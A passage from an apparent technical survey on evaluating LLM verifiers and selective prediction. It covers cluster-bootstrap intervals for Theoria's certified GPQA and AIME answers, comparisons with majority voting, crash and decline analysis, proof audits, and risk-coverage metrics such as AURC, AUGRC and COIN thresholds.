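The 105 certified answers in the strong GPQA runs come from only 47 different questions. If Theoria certifies the same mistake in all three runs, the pooled count includes three errors, but they are evidence of failure on only one question. An interval that treats all 105 answers as independent is therefore too narrow.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variation in a benchmark score. One is the choice of questions, some of which are harder than others. The other is the randomness of the model's answer to a given question. If x is the model's average score on a question, σ² the variance of its answers to that question, n the number of questions and K the number of answers to each, the variance of the overall score is

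[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n.

Repeating the questions reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, answering each question three times reduces the variance by 44%. Using three times as many questions reduces it by 67%, which is the limit of what repeating the original questions could achieve. Miller also found that, on a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the dependence between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error.

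Gupta and colleagues handled the repeated runs with a cluster bootstrap, which treats each question and all its runs as one unit. The procedure draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and includes all three runs of a question each time it is drawn. It then calculates the precision of the certified answers in that sample. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 20,000 such samples. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in the same way when a test repeats questions.

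The bootstrap gives an interval of 77.7% to 95.8% for 92 correct answers out of 105. This is about 1.4 times as wide as the interval from Wilson's formula, 80.0% to 92.6%, which assumes 105 independent answers. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 105 answers give about as much precision as 51 independent ones, which is close to the number of different questions.

Even the cluster bootstrap can be too optimistic when precision is high and the sample is small. On AIME, it gives an interval of 77.8% to 100% for 18 correct answers out of 19. Only one problem produced a certified error, and 36% of bootstrap samples of 30 problems leave it out. Those samples have perfect precision, which puts the upper limit at 100%. Wilson's interval for the same data is 75.4% to 99.1%, so its lower limit is below the bootstrap's even though it doesn't account for repeated problems.

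*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) simulated data with about three observations per group and found that plain cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. Adding one artificial group with one success and one failure before resampling largely corrected this. The same adjustment would be sensible for the AIME result.

### The same tokens spent on voting

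Theoria used an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per GPQA question. A single answer from the solver used 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens. Comparing certified answers with the solver's first answer therefore doesn't show whether using the same computation to generate more answers would have helped just as much.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested this for seven ways of improving a model's reasoning, including self-criticism, debate and asking the model to pick the best of its eight attempts. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the questions came from two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number of output tokens. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse. When the smallest model chose among its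 own eight attempts, it was 8 to 11 points less accurate than a majority vote among the same attempts. For the largest model, the difference was about two points or less and could have been due to chance.

Mirzaei's methods answer every question, whereas Theoria can decline, so Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison for selective prediction. Theoria uses about as many output tokens as 8.5 ordinary solver answers, so they gave self-consistency eight samples from Qwen3-14B per GPQA question and accepted an answer only when all eight agreed. This method accepted answers to 35 of the 100 questions, and 29 were correct, a precision of 82.9%. The three Theoria runs had 28 correct out of 33 certified, 31 out of 35, and 33 out of 37, for a pooled precision of 87.6% at the same coverage.

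Theoria's precision is 4.8 percentage points higher, a difference of fewer than two correct answers per run. A paired bootstrap gives an interval of −8.2 to +18.5 points. It resamples whole questions, keeping each question's Theoria runs and eight samples together, so part of the effect of a question that is hard for both methods cancels out in the difference. The interval is still so wide that either method could be substantially better.

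The grading also adds some doubt to the comparison with self-consistency. Self-consistency returned option letters, which a program can compare directly with the key. Theoria's answers were often in free form, so gpt-oss-20b graded them. Gupta and colleagues could match 72 of the 105 certified answers to an option by simple rules, and the grader was right on all 72. Its grades for the other 33 have no independent check. If it wrongly accepted five of these, Theoria's precision would be 87/105, or 82.9%, the same as self-consistency's. The grader also made no mistakes on 200 constructed GPQA cases, but these were option letters, option texts and blank answers, which are easier to grade than paraphrases.

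### When a sample has no answer

Of the 800 samples used for the eight-sample vote, 107 contained no readable answer, and most of these were empty. The comparison above counts each such sample as a vote against the leading option, so self-consistency declines if even one of the eight samples has no readable answer. The alternative is to ignore these samples and require agreement only among the rest.

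The table shows the strictest possible vote under each rule. Its token columns express the cost as a multiple of Theoria's.

| Samples | Output tokens | Input and output tokens | Correct, if blanks count as dissent | Correct, if blanks are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 29 of 35 | 47 of 57 |
| 19 | 2.24 | 0.99 | 23 of 28 | 40 of 47 |
| 30 | 3.54 | 1.57 | 19 of 21 | 38 of 41 |

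With eight samples, ignoring blanks raises coverage from 35% to 57%, while precision barely changes, from 82.9% to 82.5%. This adds 22 questions, and the voted answer was correct on 18 of them. Blanks are therefore weak evidence that the agreed answer is wrong, and counting them as dissent greatly understates how useful the baseline could be.

Theoria averaged 30.7 correct and 4.3 wrong answers per run, compared with 47 and 10 for the eight-sample vote that ignores blanks. Under the penalty score from the Humanity's Last Exam section, voting scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2.9 times the credit for a correct one. Above 7.1 times, Theoria's score is negative, and declining every question would score higher.

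Accepting a question when all the non-blank answers from thirty samples agreed gave 38 correct answers and three wrong ones. This beats Theoria's average on both counts but uses 1.57 times as many tokens in total. When most samples are blank, the rule can accept a question based on only a few answers. Of the 41 accepted questions, one had only three non-blank answers and another had four. Requiring at least five leaves 39 accepted questions, 37 of them correct.

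The advantage of a larger vote also depends on how blanks are counted. If blanks count as dissent and the required agreement is set to give 35% coverage, 30 samples produce 29 correct answers out of 35, the same as eight samples. Reporting results under only one rule for counting blanks would be misleading.

Equal token counts also don't mean equal computation. Models differ in how much computation they need per token, and input tokens usually need less than output tokens. Theoria processes 1.6 input tokens for each output token, while an ordinary solver answer uses only 0.15. Matching output tokens alone therefore favours Theoria, and including its input raises the number of samples that matches its token use from about eight to 19. Mirzaei found the same effect for models that choose among their own attempts, because they have to reread every attempt.

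Besides using Theoria or voting, a system can divide its budget between generating several solutions and checking each one several times. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should increase 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks. Gupta and colleagues did not test such combinations, nor a holistic judge with the same budget. The omission of the judge is notable because holistic judges matched Theoria's precision on Humanity's Last Exam.

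### Crashes and failed constructions

Theoria's uncertified attempts include two recorded outcomes. In a decline, the system finishes and returns no answer. In an execution error, it never finishes.

| Runs | Attempts | Certified | Declined | Execution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, strong | 300 | 105 | 83 | 112 |
| GPQA, budget | 400 | 122 | 182 | 96 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 300 | 24 | 241 | 35 |
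| AIME, strong | 90 | 19 | 2 | 69 |
| AIME, budget | 90 | 24 | 10 | 56 |

In the strong GPQA runs, 109 of the 112 execution errors were stalls in the agent loop, the cycle of model calls each component uses to do its work. Leaving out the errors would raise coverage from 35.0% to 55.9% on GPQA and from 21.1% to 90.5% on AIME. Including them is better here because, unlike the expired logins on Humanity's Last Exam, these stalls come from the system itself and users would encounter them too.

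Theoria's high precision on AIME may have come mainly from which attempts finished without crashing, rather than from which answers it declined. In 90 attempts, it certified 18 correct answers and one wrong one, a precision of 94.7%, and declined only two. Releasing the answer from every finished attempt would have given a precision between 86% and 95%, depending on whether the two declined answers were correct. Finished attempts could have been more accurate if, for example, easier problems led to shorter proofs and fewer stalls. The judges may still have contributed, because some attempts could have stalled after a rejection, and the ones that finished had passed through judging and possibly repair.

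Declines also have more than one cause. Gupta and colleagues traced the causes in a separate run on 100 problems, with Qwen3-14B in every role and lower limits on retries. Twelve attempts ended in execution errors and 88 finished. Of the finished attempts, 60 ended because the formalizer had not produced a valid proof; 8 of these had reached a judge on an earlier try, and 52 never did. In another 15, the formalizer rejected the solver's solution before any judging. So 67 of the 88 finished attempts never reached a judge.

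Many of the invalid proofs had a clerical error. The first entry in each state is reserved for the answer, but in 117 of 277 responses the formalizer put a fact's label there. This error doesn't show whether the solver's answer was right.

With the same limits on retries, replacing Qwen3-14B with gpt-oss-20b as the formalizer raised coverage on GPQA from 14.5% to 30.0% and precision from 81.0% to 90.0%. Gupta and colleagues did not trace construction failures in both sets of runs, so the reason for the improvement is uncertain. More lenient judging probably doesn't explain it, because that would normally raise coverage but lower precision.

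Mirzaei describes a similar hidden failure in Reflexion, the self-criticism method that Sedoc and colleagues also tested. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never retried, and the method became ordinary single-answer solving. This could not be detected from the accuracy score alone. To detect such failures, researchers need to record how often each stage runs.

### What a decline says about the answer

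These failures make it hard to treat a decline as evidence of error. In the strong GPQA runs, the solver's first answer was correct in 169 of the 300 attempts, and Theoria certified 92 correct answers. If the first answer was also correct in those 92 attempts, 77 of the 195 uncertified attempts (39%) began with a correct answer. On average, then, an uncertified answer was much less likely to be right than a certified one.

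This average combines 83 declines with 112 execution errors, and the published totals are consistent with very different shares of correct answers among the declines. For example, if crashes are unrelated to correctness, 56% of the crashed attempts, or 63, began with a correct answer. That would leave only 14 correct answers among the 83 declines, or 17%, and a decline would be strong evidence of a mistake.

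If crashes mostly affect hard questions and only 30% of those attempts, or 34, began with a correct answer, the declines would contain 43 correct answers, or 52%. That is almost the solver's overall accuracy of 56%, so a decline would barely change the probability that an answer is correct. Grading the solver's answers separately for crashes, failed constructions and judges' rejections would show which case is closer to the truth.

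When the judges did reject steps, they usually gave reasons that the format should help to expose. Across 1,878 rejections in 67 run files, hidden premises accounted for 44.4% of the 4,547 issues listed and fabricated citations for 14.9%. Misapplied theorems made up 24.6% and arithmetic errors 11.2%. The system assigned these labels, and nobody independently checked whether the errors were real. The percentages therefore describe what the judges objected to and cannot confirm the detection rates from the planted-error test.

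### Certificates that depend on a convention

In the strong GPQA runs, 54 of the 105 certificates were unconditional, and the other 51 depended on at least one convention that Theoria had added to the proof and recorded.

| Certificate | Correct | Precision | 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 52 of 54 | 96.3% | 90.6% to 100% | 18.0% |
| With a recorded convention | 40 of 51 | 78.4% | 62.5% to 92.7% | 17.0% |

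Conditional certificates account for 11 of the 13 certified errors. Releasing only unconditional certificates would leave 52 correct answers and two wrong ones over the three runs, instead of 92 and 13. Keeping the conditional certificates adds 40 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about 3.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Because Theoria records which certificates are conditional, users can choose whether to keep them without an answer key.

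The difference in precision does not show that adding a convention causes errors. Theoria adds conventions only to resolve rejections, so every argument in this group had already drawn a rejection. These arguments may come from harder or more ambiguous questions, and their answers could have been wrong before Theoria added anything. The groups also aren't fixed sets of questions, since the same question can receive an unconditional certificate in one run and a conditional one in another.

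Conventions could still cause some errors. If a convention narrows the question, as in the example restricted to quantum field theories, the certified proof may answer a different question from the one posed. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly switching the convention stage on or off for arguments that reach it and comparing the answers the system eventually releases. Without that stage, Theoria would decline some of these arguments and repair others, which might lower coverage, improve the answers or both.

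### Correct answers with rejected proofs

Precision measured against an answer key doesn't directly show whether the proof is sound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists ways invalid reasoning can lead to a correct answer. In one case, a model set up the wrong equation, solved it to get −827, and then simply gave the correct answer, 73, in the next step. In another, the question asked only for the sum of two numbers, and the model's wrong pair, 7 and 22, had the same sum as the right one, 9 and 20.

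Gupta and colleagues therefore used outside language models to audit the proofs behind the 105 certified GPQA answers. They gave each model the problem, the proof, its conclusion and any recorded conventions, but not the answer key. They instructed it to decide whether the argument established its conclusion, and not to solve the problem. A GPT-family model audited all 105 proofs.

| | Proof accepted | Proof rejected | Total |
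|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the key | 67 | 25 | 92 |
| Answer does not match | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 71 | 34 | 105 |

The auditor accepted 67.6% of the proofs, although 87.6% of the answers matched the key. In 25 cases the answer was correct but the auditor rejected its proof. Of the 34 rejected proofs, 20 left a required step unsupported and 14 had a step the auditor marked as incorrect. Of the 300 attempts, 67 (22%) produced both a correct answer and a proof the auditor accepted.

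The auditor also accepted proofs with correct answers more often than proofs with wrong ones (73% versus 31%). Releasing only the proofs it accepted would raise precision from 87.6% to 94.4% and lower coverage from 35.0% to 23.7%. This suggests the rejections were not arbitrary, but it does not establish that every rejected proof was unsound.

A second auditor, from the Claude family, assessed only 57 of the 105 proofs before the audit was interrupted. The two auditors both accepted 32 of these, both rejected 14 and disagreed on 11. Gupta and colleagues combined the available verdicts using different rules, which gave acceptance rates between 61.0% and 67.6% for all 105 proofs. This range reflects the choice of rule and is not a confidence interval.

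Cohen's kappa, a common measure of such agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Two auditors who each accept 90% of proofs at random will agree on 82%, so raw agreement can be high even when their verdicts are unrelated. Kappa is 0 in that case and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.57 for the GPT and Claude auditors, but between −0.01 and 0.04 for pairs of open-weight auditors, which accepted about 89% to 94% of the proofs. Two of the open-weight auditors, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, had earlier judged and written the proofs, so their high acceptance rates are weak evidence of soundness.

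The proprietary auditors could also be wrong, in either direction. They saw a shortened version of each proof, which gave the final entry and justification for each step but left out the full list of facts established at that point, so some apparent gaps may not exist in the full proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs (2025)*, an automatic grader scored proofs more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. It sometimes treated a fatal gap as a minor omission, and it gave too much credit to invalid arguments that used sophisticated methods.

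No human expert or formal proof checker assessed Theoria's proofs, so the share that are sound is unknown. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) did compare its automatic grader with human graders, using 840 solutions from 14 models. Averaged for each model, the automatic and human grades had a correlation of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends human checks for individual solutions, since errors on single proofs can cancel out in an average.

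Gupta and colleagues suggest translating some of the proofs into Lean and separately checking that each formal statement matches the original problem. Human experts could assess the others. They would need to examine a sample of the 71 accepted proofs as well as the 34 rejected ones, because reviewing only disputed cases would introduce bias.

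## Verifiers that give a score: error at every level of coverage

Most of the verifiers so far either certify an answer or decline it, so each run has one coverage and one precision. Others return a score and let the user choose the cut-off. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) studied a simple version in which a language model answers a multiple-choice question, then reads its answer in a second pass and estimates the probability that it is correct. The value of this self-check depended heavily on the benchmark, the model and the score Phalod compared it with.

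### From ten scores to a curve

The user turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold and certifying every answer that scores at or above it. Each threshold is an operating point with its own two-by-two table. The invented example below lists ten answers, three of them wrong, in order of score. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that answer's score.

| Rank | Score | Answer | Coverage | Wrong answers certified | Error among certified |
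|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | correct | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.94 | correct | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | correct | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.84 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.79 | correct | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.71 | correct | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.62 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 0.48 | correct | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.35 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.20 | correct | 100% | 3 | 30.0% |

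Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. It stays at zero for the first three answers, rises to 25% at the fourth, which is wrong, and falls as more correct answers are included. It rises again at the seventh and ninth answers, which are also wrong. Every risk-coverage curve ends at the solver's overall error rate, which here is 30%.

The two common ways to report a point on the curve are error at fixed coverage and coverage at fixed error. Error at fixed coverage is the height of the curve at a chosen coverage. In the example, it is 25% at 80% coverage. Coverage at fixed error is the largest share of questions the system can answer without exceeding an error limit. In the example, it is 60% for a limit of 20% and 30% for a limit of 10%. The curve can cross a limit more than once. Here, the error is above 20% at 40% coverage but back within the limit at 50%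 and 60%.

### A model that checks its own answers

Phalod tested five open-weight models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. It calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each option and took the most probable option as the model's answer, so the models did not have to write out answers. LL-SUM adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, while LL-AVG divides this sum by the number of tokens so that longer options are not at a disadvantage. With either method, a softmax turns the options' values into shares that add up to 1, and the chosen option's share is the confidence score.

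The self-check, called Self-Verify, takes the answer chosen by LL-AVG and asks the same model whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the next word is "True", divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Self-Verify requires a second pass through the model, while the other two scores come from the first.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which Self-Verify worked best. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

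| Benchmark | Score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | LL-AVG | 36.9% | 36.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-Verify | 27.1% | 12.1% | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | LL-SUM | 23.5% | 14.8% | 67.9% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | LL-AVG | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-Verify | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
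| TruthfulQA | LL-SUM | 37.5% | 25.7% | 35.1% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, using Self-Verify instead of LL-AVG reduced the error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% and raised coverage at 10% error from 0.9% to 46.3%. Both methods score the same answers, 60.2% of which are correct, so the identity from the first section gives the accuracy of the declined answers. When each method declined its lowest-scoring fifth, only about 9% of the answers declined by Self-Verify were correct, compared with 49% for LL-AVG.

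LL-AVG is a weak baseline, however. Its error on ARC-Challenge was 36.2% at 50% coverage and 39.8% with no selection, so it was hardly better than selecting answers at random. LL-SUM was much stronger. It had a lower error than Self-Verify at 80% coverage, but Self-Verify was better at 50% coverage and under the strict 10% limit.

LL-SUM can also choose a different option from LL-AVG, and Phalod graded LL-SUM on the options it chose. On ARC-Challenge, LL-SUM's error at 80% coverage was 23.5%. Even if every answer in its lowest-scoring fifth were wrong, its overall error would be 0.8 × 23.5% + 20%, or 38.8%. LL-AVG's overall error was 39.8%, so LL-SUM must have chosen more correct answers. Its lower error at 80% coverage therefore doesn't show that it was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

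On TruthfulQA, LL-SUM beat the self-check on all four measures without a second pass. Phalod suggests that a model's self-check may detect fragile reasoning but miss fluent falsehoods, and presents this as an interpretation because the two benchmarks differ in several ways.

Some of the other models did worse. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B got 73.5% of all its answers wrong, but 81.6% of the half with the highest self-check scores. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, changing the opening sentence of the verification prompt lowered the error at half coverage from 52.3% to 46.2%. All of these models are small, and the tests used only multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence of how well frontier models can check longer solutions.

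### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many scores often want one number for the whole curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. If R_k is the error among the k highest-scoring answers and n is the number of answers, then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + ⋯ + Rₙ)/n.

A lower AURC is better. For the ten answers above, the errors in the last column add up to 1.786, so the AURC is 0.179. A random ranking would have an average AURC of 0.30, the same as the solver's error rate.

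Publications don't all calculate the area the same way. Phalod adds a starting point with zero coverage and 100% error, then joins the points with straight lines. This would raise the area for the ten answers to 0.214, but with a thousand answers the difference would be less than 0.001.

The AURC also depends on how often the solver is wrong. A perfect ranking puts every correct answer above every wrong one, but the curve still has to rise to the overall error rate r at full coverage. For a large test, Geifman and colleagues approximate the resulting area as

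r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

An ideal score has an AURC of 0.05 when the solver is wrong 30% of the time. A random ranking has the same AURC when the solver is wrong only 5% of the time. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that the same AURC can therefore come from an ideal score for one classifier and a useless score for another.

To correct for this, Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking and call the result the excess AURC, or E-AURC. A perfect ranking of the ten answers would put the three mistakes last and have an AURC of 0.065, so the E-AURC is 0.114. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* divides the E-AURC by that of a random ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The ten answers score 0.48.

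For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a perfect ranking of the LL-AVG answers would have an AURC of about 0.09. Self-Verify's AURC was 0.143, or about 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1, and LL-AVG's was 0.364, or about 0.89. LL-SUM cannot be placed on this scale because Phalod does not report its overall accuracy. Its raw AURC was 0.154, close to Self-Verify's, but LL-SUM had the lower error at 80% coverage and Self-Verify had the lower error at 50%, so the two scores suit different users.

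### One confident mistake

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to mistakes with high scores. A wrong answer at the top of the ranking counts as an error at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is a large share of the few answers certified. In a test of ten answers, moving a mistake from first to second place lowers the AURC by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

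The table compares the ranking of the ten answers above, labeled A, with two other rankings and a perfect one. AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. Ties count as half. A random ranking averages 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Ranking | Positions of wrong answers | Solver's accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
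| A | 4, 7, 9 | 70% | 0.667 | 0.179 | 0.115 |
| B | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| C | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 60% | 0.625 | 0.263 | 0.170 |
| Perfect | 8, 9, 10 | 70% | 1 | 0.065 | 0.045 |

Rankings A and B both order 14 of the 21 pairs correctly, but B's AURC is almost twice A's and worse than the 0.30 of a random ranking. Ranking C has a less accurate solver and a lower AUROC than B, but a better AURC.

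Traub and colleagues therefore replace the selective risk with a "generalized risk", the number of certified wrong answers divided by *all* questions. For ranking A, this is 0 for the first three answers, 0.1 for the next three, 0.2 for the seventh and eighth, and 0.3 for the last two. The area under this curve is the AUGRC. Joining the points with straight lines from zero coverage and zero risk gives (1.3 − 0.15)/10 = 0.115. With A as the solver's accuracy, this agrees with their formula:

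AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × A(1 − A) + (1 − A)²/2.

For ranking A, the first term, which measures how far the ranking falls short of perfect, is 0.070. The second is 0.045, the lowest AUGRC possible with this solver. Moving a mistake down one place lowers the AUGRC by 0.01 wherever the mistake starts, and the AUGRC always improves when the accuracy or the AUROC rises while the other stays the same.

The choice of measure can change which method looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores for image classifiers, and the top three changed on five of six datasets when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the system with lower accuracy and poorer ranking had the better AURC. The other system made 446 mistakes, but its four most confident ones were enough to produce peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. The images behind the most confident mistakes were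 ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may also magnify labeling errors.

AUGRC also has a weakness, which is that it does not distinguish A from B. Someone who needs only the three safest answers would get no mistakes with A and one with B, but someone who needs eight would get two with A and one with B. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) similarly warns that a method with a good area can still be worse at the coverage a user needs. Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for comparing methods in general and recommend the selective risk for judging a system at a chosen threshold.

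Neither area accounts for how harmful each mistake is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with mistakes in the same positions always have the same AURC, however much the harm from those mistakes differs.

### High AUROC, few usable answers

The error among certified answers depends on how many of the solver's answers are correct, but AUROC does not. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-1.5B's self-check had an AUROC of 0.765, yet it could certify only 9.6% of the questions at an error of 10%.

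This follows from the odds formula. An error of 10% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a correct answer. The model was right on 49.2% of the questions, so its odds before verification were slightly below 1 to 1. To reach 9 to 1, the verifier had to accept correct answers at 9.3 times the rate of wrong ones. It did so only at a threshold so high that it declined about 82% of the correct answers.

A higher AUROC doesn't always mean a better system. With Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, Self-Verify had a higher AUROC than LL-SUM (0.759 versus 0.693) but a worse AURC (0.275 versus 0.233), because LL-SUM chose more correct answers.

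Tied scores can make a low error rate impossible. Suppose a solver gets 50 of 100 questions right, and all 50 correct answers share the highest score with ten wrong ones. The other 40 wrong answers score lower. The AUROC is 0.90, but no threshold can separate the ten wrong answers from the correct ones, so the lowest possible error is 10/60, or 16.7%, and coverage at 10% error is zero.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found this kind of cluster with semantic entropy in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). To compute this score, they sample ten answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and measure how widely the samples are spread over the groups. If all ten mean the same, the entropy is zero. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, many correct answers and many wrong ones had almost no entropy. Phillips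 and colleagues call these mistakes "confidently wrong", and they keep the error rate above a minimum however strict the threshold is.

A yes-or-no certificate is the extreme case, with only two possible scores. Apart from certifying everything or nothing, it has a single operating point. AURC is computed from a whole curve, so software has to fill in the missing points. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, treats tied answers as if they were in random order and uses the expected error. On the 200-question table from the first section, this method gives an AURC of 0.147. But most of that curve describes systems that release a random subset of the certified answers, or add randomly chosen declined ones, which nobody would do in practice.

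AUROC has the same problem. For a certificate it reduces to (1 + β − α)/2, where β is the share of correct answers accepted and α is the share of wrong answers accepted. On Humanity's Last Exam, this gives 0.68 for Theoria and 0.70 for the holistic judge that could abstain. The values are almost equal even though the judge certified much more, including more of the wrong answers. The four counts are more informative than either summary.

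A verifier that records more than its verdict can have additional operating points. Theoria, for example, records added conventions, so users can choose between two operating points, accepting every certificate or only the unconditional ones.

### Ranking well and hitting a target

To calculate coverage at 10% error, Phalod used the answer key to set the threshold on the same questions used to measure coverage. In practice, someone has to choose the threshold on earlier, graded questions, and the error on new questions may differ from the error on those. Phillips and colleagues measured this difference.

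The study used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, one on general knowledge and two on biology and medicine. It used about 150 questions per benchmark to choose the threshold and another 150 to test it. For each target error rate between 5% and 30%, it took the loosest threshold that met the target on the first group, then measured the error on the second. The target calibration error (TCE) is the average distance between the target and the measured error.

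The comparison included semantic entropy and a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. With Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, both had an AUROC of 0.752, but semantic entropy missed the target error rate by an average of 21.5 percentage points and the probe by 7.4. The size of this difference is uncertain because the 21.5-point figure has a bootstrap standard deviation of about 15 points.

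A score that ranks answers better can even miss the target by more. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, combining semantic entropy with the probe raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 and cut the E-AURC from 0.094 to 0.046, but the average miss grew from 4.5 to 7.7 points. Across all models and benchmarks, Phillips and colleagues found that adding the probe usually improved both the ranking and the TCE. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest benchmark.

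TCE can mislead when read alone. It uses the absolute distance from the target, so when the target is 20%, an error of 5% counts as much as an error of 35%, although only the second exceeds the limit. It also penalises systems that certify nothing, because Phillips and colleagues then substitute the model's overall error rate. On MedicalQA, Gemma was wrong 82.7% of the time, and six of its seven scores had an identical TCE of 0.657. Using the substitution at every target would give about the same value, so these scores apparently led to no certified answers. One of them had an AUROC of 0.789. Reporting coverage next to TCE would distinguish such a system from one that releases many wrong answers.

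Sampling error accounts for part of the misses. If 50 of the 150 graded answers pass a threshold and five of those 50 are wrong, the observed error is 10%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target makes this worse, because it favours thresholds that happened to do well on those questions. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn that the error at such thresholds can exceed the limit on new data. They instead use a method that allows for sampling error when setting the threshold.

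## Setting the error limit in advance: COIN and its relatives

Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds that met an error target on earlier questions, but these often missed the target on new ones. A stricter approach adds a margin for sampling error. The user sets an error limit for accepted answers, such as 10%, and a confidence level, such as 95%. A procedure then uses a set of graded questions, called the calibration set, to find a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit. At 95% confidence, it may choose a threshold that exceeds the limit for at most one calibration set in twenty. The user thus sets the minimum certified precision in advance and then measures coverage.

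Uncertainty scores for language models are often heuristic, as Dong and Shinnou (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. The guarantee still holds because it comes from the graded questions, and a poor score only reduces the number of answers the system can accept.

### How COIN chooses a threshold

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models that give one answer per question. It scores the uncertainty of each answer, using predictive entropy for multiple-choice questions and semantic entropy for open questions. Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options.

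COIN first counts, for each possible threshold, how many calibration answers would pass and how many of those are wrong. It uses these two counts to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. It then starts with a strict threshold and loosens it for as long as the bound stays within the limit.

The invented example below uses 300 calibration questions, a limit of 10% and 95% confidence.

| Answers accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
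|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| 180 | 10 | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| 220 | 17 | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| 270 | 18 | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 30 | 10.0% | 13.3% |

COIN would choose the third threshold, which accepts 60% of the questions. Someone who looked only at the observed error would accept all 300 answers, with no margin. COIN stops before the fifth threshold, even though that threshold's bound is below 10%, because the fourth failed.

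### The exact binomial bound

The upper bound comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the true error rate is R, the number of errors among m accepted answers follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the largest R for which seeing w errors or fewer would still have a probability of at least 5%. It solves

Σ C(m, j) Rʲ(1 − R)ᵐ⁻ʲ = 0.05, with the sum running from j = 0 to w.

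With no errors, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − R)ᵐ = 0.05. To claim an error rate of at most 5%, 0.95ᵐ must be no more than 0.05. It is 0.0510 for 58 accepted answers and 0.0485 for 59, so the claim requires at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. A limit of 10% requires 29, and a limit of 1% requires 299. The 5% limit requires 93 accepted answers if one is wrong and 124 if two are.

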